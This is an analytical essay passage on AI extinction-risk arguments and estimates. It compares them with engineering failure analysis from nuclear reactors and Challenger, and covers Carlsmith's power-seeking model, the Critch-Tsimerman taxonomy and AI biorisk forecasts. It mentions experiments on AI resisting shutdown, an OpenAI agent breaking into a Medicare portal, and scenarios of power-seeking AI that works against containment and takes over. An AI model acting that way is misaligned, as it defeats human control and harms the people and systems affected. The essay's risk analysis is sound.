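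Alexander also makes a mistake when he writes that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. AI, a pandemic and an asteroid can't each have a 50% chance of being what ends humanity, since at most one of them can be. His rule depends on dividing the possibilities into two equally likely parts, which is no more justified than dividing them into a hundred.

Cowen also made an argument that Alexander doesn't address in his reply. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so staying as we are isn't an option. People should therefore ask whether they would prefer an upheaval with the benefits of AI or one without them. This is more sensible than the fallacy, because Cowen compares two choices without promising that everything will be fine. However, the comparison requires some view of how much AI adds to the danger,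 and Cowen says nobody can have one. He does take a view on the benefits, since he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad.

Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some of it, so he doesn't ignore the risk. According to the description of *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he wants the worriers to make a more convincing case, and thinks they are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a danger that is far from certain. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he is mainly setting a standard for when governments may restrict people.

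### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Even a low risk of extinction may be worth acting on, because the size of a loss matters as well as its probability. But this reasoning goes wrong if any chance of a huge loss, however small or poorly supported, is enough to determine what people do.

Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it sensible to bet on God. Imagine a stranger who demands $100 and says that otherwise he will press a button that kills all eight billion people on Earth. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. Multiplying gives an expected loss of 0.008 lives, and you might decide to keep your money. So he changes his story, and now the button will kill eight quadrillion people on hidden planets:

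8,000,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

If your probability stays the same, you should now pay. He has offered no new evidence, only a bigger number, and he can keep raising it until multiplying it by your probability justifies paying him.

Philosophers disagree about how to resolve this problem. One option is to assign probabilities that fall at least as fast as the threatened loss grows, but it is hard to justify why they always should. Another is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero, but this lets people ignore a large danger by dividing it into enough small ones. There is also a tiny chance that the stranger will press the button only if you pay him. When nothing supports his threat over this possibility, the two roughly cancel out, and the $100 is better spent on something else.

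A warning about AI becomes a Pascal's mugging when someone admits that they can't defend the probability and says that the stakes make up for it. Most people who warn about AI don't argue this way. Alexander, for example, thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that AI kills everyone, and anyone who believed that would take precautions without multiplying the probability by billions of lives. Tiny chances can also be used to justify opposite policies. Cowen notes that AI could help with other threats to humanity's existence, so a ban on advanced AI might save everyone or might leave them without the system that would have stopped a pandemic. To decide whether to support a ban, people need evidence about how likely each outcome is.

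Gowers gives an example that is harder to classify. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. A tenth of a percentage point is far larger than one in a trillion, so this isn't obviously a Pascal's mugging. But the calculation isn't evidence that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, and the result depends on what "0.1%" means. If the risk is 10% and mathematicians remove a thousandth of it, the risk falls by 0.01 percentage points and the expected number of lives saved is about 800,000. The case for paying them depends mostly on whether their research would make AI safer, and people can examine that research directly.

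### What Pinker and Alexander disagree about

Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Robbins reports that Pinker lists safeguards for AI, including liability for harm. But Pinker rejects the idea that a superintelligent machine is likely to exterminate us, and according to Robbins, he called Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points". His first example of a preposterous scenario is the well-known one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses our bodies as raw material. He also thinks this kind of pessimism may be counterproductive.

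Pinker first argues that people who expect doom treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals to humans to AI until it becomes omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that his argument doesn't require omniscience. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point AI will be more intelligent than people. He adds that the models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, so the abilities seem to improve together.

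Alexander has the stronger argument about progress. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had also been alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would improve exponentially. By October 2026, Alexander could point out that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. But mathematics doesn't require laboratory experiments, so this success doesn't answer Pinker's point about them. An AI designing a pathogen might need many rounds of testing, which take time and might attract attention. Whether a superintelligence could kill everyone depends heavily on how much intelligence can make up for a lack of experiments, and that is an open question.

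Pinker and Alexander also disagree about who would be in control. By Robbins's account, Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over power to the machines. Pinker has made a similar argument before. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote his advice for dealing with an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof computer: "don't build one". They agree that people can decide what to build, but reply that a superintelligence, once built, could probably obtain resources without human help. That reply depends largely on defining superintelligence as better than humans at almost everything, including persuasion. Under that definition, almost any barrier that depends on outwitting the machine will fail, and the open question is whether such a machine is possible.

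Pinker and Alexander concede more than their tone suggests. Pinker says they agree on almost everything, and he grants that AI's dangers are real. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, although he sees no reason for it to stop just short of human ability. According to Robbins, Alexander thinks the only ways forward are for alignment research to succeed or for the world to permanently ban minds smarter than ours. So he could support a ban if the research failed, even though he doesn't want to ban AI now.

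Pinker's distinction between practical precautions and forecasts of extinction is useful, but much of the research bears on both. An experiment on whether an AI system resists being switched off is ordinary product safety, and its result is also evidence about whether people could lose control of a more capable system. Someone who ignored everything connected with doom would have to ignore that experiment too.

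### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Even people who think the risk is real might want to hear less about it if the talk does harm. Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. The dispute has split researchers. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a 2022 talk in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had only recently learned that AI ethics and AI safety were different fields, and that their communities "despise each other".

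Swoboda and colleagues turn the distraction claim into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects, and the second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. They find weaknesses in each part of the first premise:

| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Their reply |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear |
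| It lets technology executives dominate policy debates and push for self-regulation | Executives dominate policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing risks down |
| It lets companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies also respond to present failures, as Google did when it took a faulty image generator offline |
| It leads politicians to focus on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

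They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, developers who worry about bias might spend their time cleaning training data, which might do little to prevent extinction. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, so the evidence is worth checking. It doesn't show whether interest in present harms would have grown faster if people had talked less about extinction.

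*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

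This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't push other worries out of people's minds. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, whose time and money are limited in a way that worry isn't. If a legislative committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year and four are about extinction, six are left for everything else, no matter how concerned its members are about privacy. A foundation's budget and a newspaper's front page are limited in the same way. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas people have been hearing about AI extinction for years.

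A newer version of the distraction claim concerns AI companies. After an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. If he is right, the harm comes from what engineers work on, and a survey of the public couldn't detect it. The break-in doesn't prove him right, because a company that never thought about extinction might have made the same mistake. It would help to know whether companies moved staff or money from ordinary security to more speculative work, and whether those that did had more break-ins. Some work would be hard to classify, because keeping an AI agent inside its test environment both protects Medicare's computers and guards against losing control of AI.

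Harford worries more broadly that AI takes attention away from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Gowers used to worry mainly about climate change and now gives some of that attention to AI. To find out whether he is typical, researchers would have to ask people about dangers unrelated to AI, then track what they vote for and donate to.

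## How engineers analyse failures that have rarely or never happened

By 1975 no large American power reactor had suffered a core melt, in which the uranium fuel overheats and melts. That year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With no core melts to count, the study team calculated the figure from the failures of pumps, valves and people, which happen much more often.

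This is an example of structured failure analysis, the step-by-step approach that some people want to apply to AI catastrophe.

### From an unwanted outcome to a safeguard

The analysts start by defining the unwanted outcome. "A nuclear disaster" is too vague to analyse, so the study team chose core melt, because a reactor can release large amounts of radioactivity only if its fuel melts.

Next they list the initiating events, which are those that could lead to that outcome. For a reactor these include a broken pipe that lets cooling water escape, and any event that forces the reactor to shut down, such as losing its outside power supply. For some time after a shutdown, the fuel can still overheat because radioactive decay keeps heating it.

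An event tree then traces what could follow from one initiating event. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks. If the emergency cooling starts, the fuel survives. If it doesn't, the fuel melts, and the tree branches again depending on whether the building around the reactor holds the radioactivity in. Analysts calculate how often the worst path occurs by multiplying the yearly rate of broken pipes by the probability of each later failure, given the failures before it.

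A fault tree works backwards from one of those failures to its possible causes. Suppose cooling water can flow through either of two valves side by side. The flow stops only if both valves jam shut, so if each jams 1% of the time, independently of the other, the flow stops 0.01% of the time. If the valves were one behind the other in a single pipe, either could stop the flow, and it would stop about 2% of the time. Fault trees work best for yes-or-no failures like these, and less well for a valve that leaks or a fire that may be small or large.

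The probabilities come from maintenance records, similar equipment in other industries or, where there are no records, expert judgement. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, examined the study at the NRC's request and accepted its use of judgement for steps that the experts knew well. They compared this to horse racing, where the final betting odds closely match the results over many races. They were more cautious about events that nobody had experienced, such as the steel vessel around the core bursting. No expert had to guess the overall probability of a core melt, which is how a p(doom) is usually produced.

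### When barriers fail together

Take a plant where an initiating event happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Two barriers stand between that event and a disaster, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the yearly rate of disasters is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is one disaster every 100,000 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables both barriers, such as a flood or a mistake that the same technician makes on each. The shared cause then strikes 0.1% of the time, and each barrier fails for reasons of its own 0.9% of the time. The chance that both fail is about 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, so the yearly rate is:

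0.1 × 0.00108 ≈ 0.00011

Disasters now happen about once every 9,000 years, roughly eleven times as often as before, although each barrier still fails 1% of the time. Someone who tested the barriers separately would see no difference. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The same calculation helps them choose a safeguard:

| Change to the plant | Disasters per year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
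| None | 0.000108 | – |
| Add a third barrier that the shared cause also disables | 0.000100 | 7% |
| Halve the number of initiating events | 0.000054 | 50% |
| Remove the shared cause | 0.000008 | 93% |
| Add a third barrier that fails independently | 0.000001 | 99% |

A third barrier of the same kind would barely help, while one of a different kind would be the best choice on the list. This ranking would hold even if initiating events were ten times as common as the analysts thought, because every rate in the table would rise tenfold. But it depends on the guess about shared causes. Without shared causes, either kind of third barrier would cut the rate by 99%.

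A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed how much shared causes matter. Safety rules required the cables of backup systems to run separately so that one fire couldn't disable them all, but the plant broke those rules. The fire, started by human error, knocked out several supposedly independent systems. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low, and were relying on a small pump meant for another purpose. They regained control of the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

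The study team estimated afterwards that a fire like this had about a 1-in-300 chance of melting the core. The last four valves shared one supply of compressed air, which the operators had used up, but the team treated them as though they had failed at random. That implied a 63% chance of their failing even earlier. Lewis and colleagues objected that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just run 250 miles on a full tank would have about a one-in-seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

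### What a run of successes shows

A record with no failures may prove little about safety. By the rule of three, if there have been no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, that is 0.3%.

The rule comes from asking how bad the failure rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If each trial has a 0.3% chance of failure, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is:

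0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the true failure rate were 0.3%, a thousand trials would produce no failures only about one time in twenty, so statisticians conventionally take 0.3% as the upper limit after a thousand trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but that many trials can't establish this. The estimate also assumes that every trial resembles the situation of interest, so a thousand fire drills in daylight would show little about evacuating a building at night.

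When the Reactor Safety Study put the yearly chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor, American reactors of the kind it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. By the rule of three, the yearly chance could still have been as high as 1.5%, or 300 times the study's estimate. Confirming the estimate by experience alone would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 600 years with 100 reactors running.

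### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The US government couldn't wait 600 years to decide whether to rely on nuclear power. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, asked Norman Rasmussen of MIT to direct the *Reactor Safety Study*. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Some officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, according to the NRC's history page on the study.

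The executive summary was reassuring. It estimated that with 100 reactors running, an accident would kill at least 1,000 people about once in a million years, as often as a meteorite would kill that many. But this comparison counted only people who died soon after the accident. A later table in the summary gave 170 cancer cases a year, mostly over a few decades, for an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance at each reactor.

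The Reactor Safety Study estimated that its accident probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The NRC then appointed Lewis's group, whose seven members included both critics and defenders of the study. The group concluded that event trees and fault trees were a sound method, and that the NRC should use them more. Its members couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. For example, the study had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

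Their most striking example concerns control rods, which shut a reactor down. The study team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, given that one rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. If one in a hundred single-rod failures also involved the other two, all three would fail once in a million attempts. The team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Nothing known about control rods favoured one method over the other, and Lewis's group wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

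They preferred an estimate that NRC staff had made from experience. During a test in Germany, operators had found the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of action. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, which implied that such systems would fail when needed four to five times as often as the study had estimated. One real failure is little evidence, but it is much easier to interpret than the square root of the product of two guesses.

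In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress, it also said that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It told its staff that they could still use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision. By contrast, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's results were too low by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were probably too high.

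About ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its main water pumps stopped, and a relief valve opened and then failed to close, letting coolant escape. A control panel light suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

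The accident combined three things that the study had identified as important sources of risk: an unplanned shutdown, a small loss of coolant and human error. Six months before the accident, Lewis's group had complained that the NRC's research and rules paid too little attention to these risks. The study was therefore a useful guide to what could go wrong, whatever the quality of its final number.

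Three Mile Island is also some evidence that the study's estimate for core melts was too low. American plants had run for several hundred reactor-years by then. If the total was 500, the estimate implied a 2.5% chance of a core melt in that time, and the top of the study's stated range implied about 12%. One accident can't show how far off the estimate was. The study did better on consequences. It predicted that most core melts would kill nobody, and very little radioactivity escaped at Three Mile Island.

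The study also improved safety directly. It found that the largest contributor to the core-melt risk in one of its two reactors was a problem with a check valve, which is meant to let water flow in only one direction. By 1978 the problem had been dealt with in the reactors that had it, and nobody had to settle first whether one in 20,000 was the right figure.

### Challenger

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports estimates ranging from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle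 every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The shuttle's 24 earlier flights without a loss were too few to support the managers, since by the rule of three they are compatible with a failure rate of about 12%. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of rockets like the shuttle's boosters, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might reduce it to a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

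People disagreed just as much about the main engines. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300 and their managers at 1 in 100,000, while an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made a rough estimate of his own. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half, after engineers had fixed many of the early faults. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so the chance per engine per mission was:

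500 / 250,000 = 1/500

This covers only unknown faults, so the full risk would be higher. It is still a guess, but readers can see how he made it and dispute a particular part, for instance by arguing that the engineers had found nearly all the faults by then.

NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. If the chance of a loss had really been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been roughly one in a million.

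NASA had also had a warning about the part that destroyed Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. In an experiment, a ring didn't fail until it was cut three times as deep as the erosion on one of those flights, so officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. If a new bridge's normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

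### Learning from near misses

O-ring erosion was a precursor to the loss of Challenger, but NASA officials counted the flights where it occurred as successes. The NRC has a programme meant to prevent this mistake at nuclear plants. Lewis's group had recommended analysing precursors as they appeared, and the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

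The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the program works. Plants report faults and incidents to the NRC, and reviewers discard the minor ones. For the rest, analysts take whatever went wrong as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the conditional probability that further failures would have damaged the core. If equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the chance of core damage rose while it was unavailable. A result of one in a million or more usually makes the event a precursor, and one in a thousand or more makes it a "significant" one.

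In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside power supply. It shut down automatically and its diesel generators started. Analysts still put the chance of core damage at four in a million, because the backup systems might have failed too. The event was one of ten precursors in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), which covers 165 reports from plants that year.

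Counting precursors can be misleading because they vary so much in severity. Of the 74 between 2015 and 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. In both, a reactor had lost outside power, which is when a plant needs its diesel generators. Generators were involved in 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, equalling the highest three-year total since the programme began. The increase isn't statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but a plant manager with money for one improvement would have a good reason to look at the generators.

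The probabilities assigned to near misses are also uncertain. From 1969 to 2005 the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions and put the chance of core damage above 1 in 10 for only three, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*. One was the Browns Ferry fire, for which the Reactor Safety Study had put the chance at about 1 in 300. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 30, though either would have justified separating the cables.

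### Analysis without probabilities

Some methods don't use probabilities. One of the best known is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It treats accidents as failures to keep a system under control, which can happen even if every part works as designed.

Analysts using STPA first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they ask what might lead a controller to make each of these mistakes. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back the emergency cooling, which was dangerous because the core was short of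 water. They did so partly because a panel light showed whether a valve had been signalled to close, not whether it had closed. An analyst could have found that weakness without knowing how often valves stick.

However, STPA can't show which dangers matter most. In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed a valve by mistake and disabled one of two cooling systems while the other was out of service for maintenance. STPA would identify closing the valve at that moment as dangerous. The operator reopened it four minutes later, and the NRC judged that the mistake had very little effect on safety. When a plant has hundreds of possible dangerous actions, engineers need some idea of how likely and how serious each one is to decide which to prevent first.

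Lewis and colleagues suggested a compromise for systems with too little data. Analysts can still draw event trees and fault trees to find possible paths to an accident, but they should state the limits of their knowledge and need not quantify everything. Where they can defend only an upper and a lower limit, they should give those. For the control rods, the study team could have reported that its estimate depended almost entirely on how often the rods failed together. Engineers would then have known what to test, instead of being left with a figure of "one in a billion" from which they could conclude that there was nothing left to find out.

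## Failure analysis applied to AI catastrophe

The reactor analysts of 1975 had no core melts to count, but they had maintenance records for pumps and valves. Anyone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has far less data. The best-known attempt at a step-by-step estimate is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The paper estimates how likely it is that people will lose control of power-seeking AI systems by 2070, with an existential catastrophe as the result.

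He split the path into six steps and gave each a conditional probability. Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, who gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published them in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Step, if all earlier steps happen | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some important tasks | 65% | 80% |
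| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look worth using | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

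Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he changed his mind about.

All six figures are Carlsmith's own judgements, but he gives reasons for them that readers can check. For example, he gave a 20% chance that the second step was false, mostly because he thought collections of specialised tools might do the work without any system that makes plans. That doubt looks weaker now, because AI models worked alone on a single task for 10 to 34 hours in the 2026 incidents described below.

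### How much the 5% depends on each step

Carlsmith wrote that his numbers should be "held very lightly", and a simple test shows why. Lowering every step by ten percentage points gives:

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 0.016

Raising every step by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, gives:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 0.127

So the total ranges from 1.6% to 12.7%, even though few people could defend an estimate of 40% over one of 30% or 50%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

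Some steps affect the total more than others. Raising or lowering a 40% step by ten percentage points changes the total by a quarter, while lowering the 95% step by ten points changes it by about a tenth. The best place to start improving the estimate is therefore the third and fifth steps, which cover how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain a failure once it had caused severe damage.

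Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. The total is a lower limit on the risk, since AI could seize power without every step happening as written. He would have added a percentage point or two for this.

Breaking the estimates into steps shows that Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree almost entirely about what happens after a trillion-dollar disaster, which a single p(doom) can't show. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four steps gives the chance of at least $1 trillion of damage by 2070, which is 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. For the last two steps together, Carlsmith's figures give 38% and the superforecasters' give 2%.

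A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and one estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, yet neither came close to disempowering humanity. Carlsmith himself expects people to respond to early failures with recalls, laws and perhaps bans. But he points out that a power-seeking AI, unlike spilled nuclear material, would work against the people trying to contain it.

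Some of the disagreement is about ethics rather than AI. The last step is to estimate the probability that permanently losing power to AI would ruin humanity's prospects, which Carlsmith considers largely an ethical question. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that step, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

When asked for the overall probability directly, the superforecasters gave 1%, five times the product of their estimates for the individual steps. Multiplying medians doesn't necessarily give the overall median, because the forecaster in the middle on one step may not be in the middle on the next. But anyone quoting "the superforecasters' estimate" has to choose between two figures from the same exercise. Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards theirs, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him.

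### Working backwards from a published number

A tree of probabilities can look like Carlsmith's without containing any new estimate. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that somebody builds AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The others are the chance that such AI takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are then incompatible with human flourishing (p₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). Doom can come by either of two paths:

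p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four parts, so they chose values that roughly reproduce famous people's published totals. Setting all four to 50% gives 19%, close to the 20% they list for Yoshua Bengio. Setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%, within the range they list for Dario Amodei. They say that the values are only illustrations and that readers shouldn't attribute them to the people named.

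The match between the formula and the headline figures is therefore not evidence for either, because the formula would have matched just as well if every figure had been ten times lower. Any confusion in the published numbers also carries over. The table of examples lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%, although he told CNN it was 10% to 20%. It lists the superforecasters' estimate as 0.38%, but that was their figure for extinction by 2100, and doom in the formula also includes permanent disempowerment.

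The formula is still useful for comparing safeguards. If all four values were 50%, halving the chance that AI starts out with bad goals would lower the total only from 18.75% to 15.6%, because an AI that starts out well might still go wrong later. Halving the chance of a takeover would cut the total in half. But whether this comparison applies to the real world depends on the four values, which nobody has measured.

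Growiec and Prettner ask how much a society that cared about everyone's welfare should pay to reduce the risk of extinction, without forecasting how likely it is. They conclude that even a low probability would justify spending far more on safety research.

### Sorting the routes without probabilities

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans according to whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. It illustrates each category with a story and gives no probabilities. Tsimerman is the mathematician whose move into AI safety led Gowers to look at the subject again.

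| Who intended to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve |
| States | Automated armies answer each border violation with a bigger one |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack in a simulated world and then carry it out |
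| AI systems | AI takes over, builds an economy that doesn't need people and uses them as raw material |

Every possible case fits at least one category, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did. If a case fits two, Critch and Tsimerman put it in the earlier one. An attack meant to kill some people that ends up killing nearly everyone counts as intentional.

A classification like this is a good way to find gaps in other people's estimates. Carlsmith considers only AI systems that seek power for themselves and explicitly excludes those that give too much power to the wrong humans. His 5% omits most of what states, companies and terrorists might do with AI, so it isn't an estimate of the total risk. The classification itself covers only killing, so it omits a future that Carlsmith does count, in which people survive but permanently lose power.

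The classification also helps match safeguards to dangers. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop a terrorist or a rogue company, but it wouldn't prevent the loss of farmland. The classification can't show which route deserves attention first, or whether any of them is likely, since someone could draw an equally complete diagram for an impossible danger.

### AI and epidemics

Researchers have collected probability estimates for parts of the human-attacker routes. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised it under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, such as matching top virologists on a test. About three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity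 and laboratory biology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also estimated the effect of safeguards. Assuming that AI had enabled half of a group of non-experts to make a dangerous virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% when the forecasters also assumed two kinds of safeguard: AI companies would keep their best models proprietary and make them harder to trick into giving forbidden help, and the law would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

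| Assumption | Yearly risk (median expert) |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

AI adds 0.95 percentage points in this forecast and the safeguards remove 0.85, about nine-tenths of the increase. Experts estimated this effect by imagining a world with the safeguards and one without, and nobody has measured it. But the estimate lets governments debate whether these two measures would work that well and what they would cost.

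Most forecasters expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert's forecast if AI reached that level was 1.5% a year, so on those figures 0.3% was already too low.

That conclusion depends on how well the test predicts what people can do in a laboratory with AI's help. Epoch AI warns that even benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills miss many real-world complications. It also warns that existing tests may not measure the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the danger.

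A group called Active Site tested this more directly with a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped people with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the results with forecasts. Forecasters expected 12% of participants to succeed without a model and 27% with one, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. Forecasters also predicted that the chance of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as likely to succeed.

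The trial took place in mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much today's far more capable models would help. But it tested one step, and forecasters with different views changed their estimates in response. Nobody can test a bare p(doom) this way. Superforecasters had predicted the result better than the biosecurity and virology experts.

A second model covers only attacks by one person acting alone. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* assumes that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make certain pathogens, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability shows how large an epidemic the model has in mind:

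12,000 / 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

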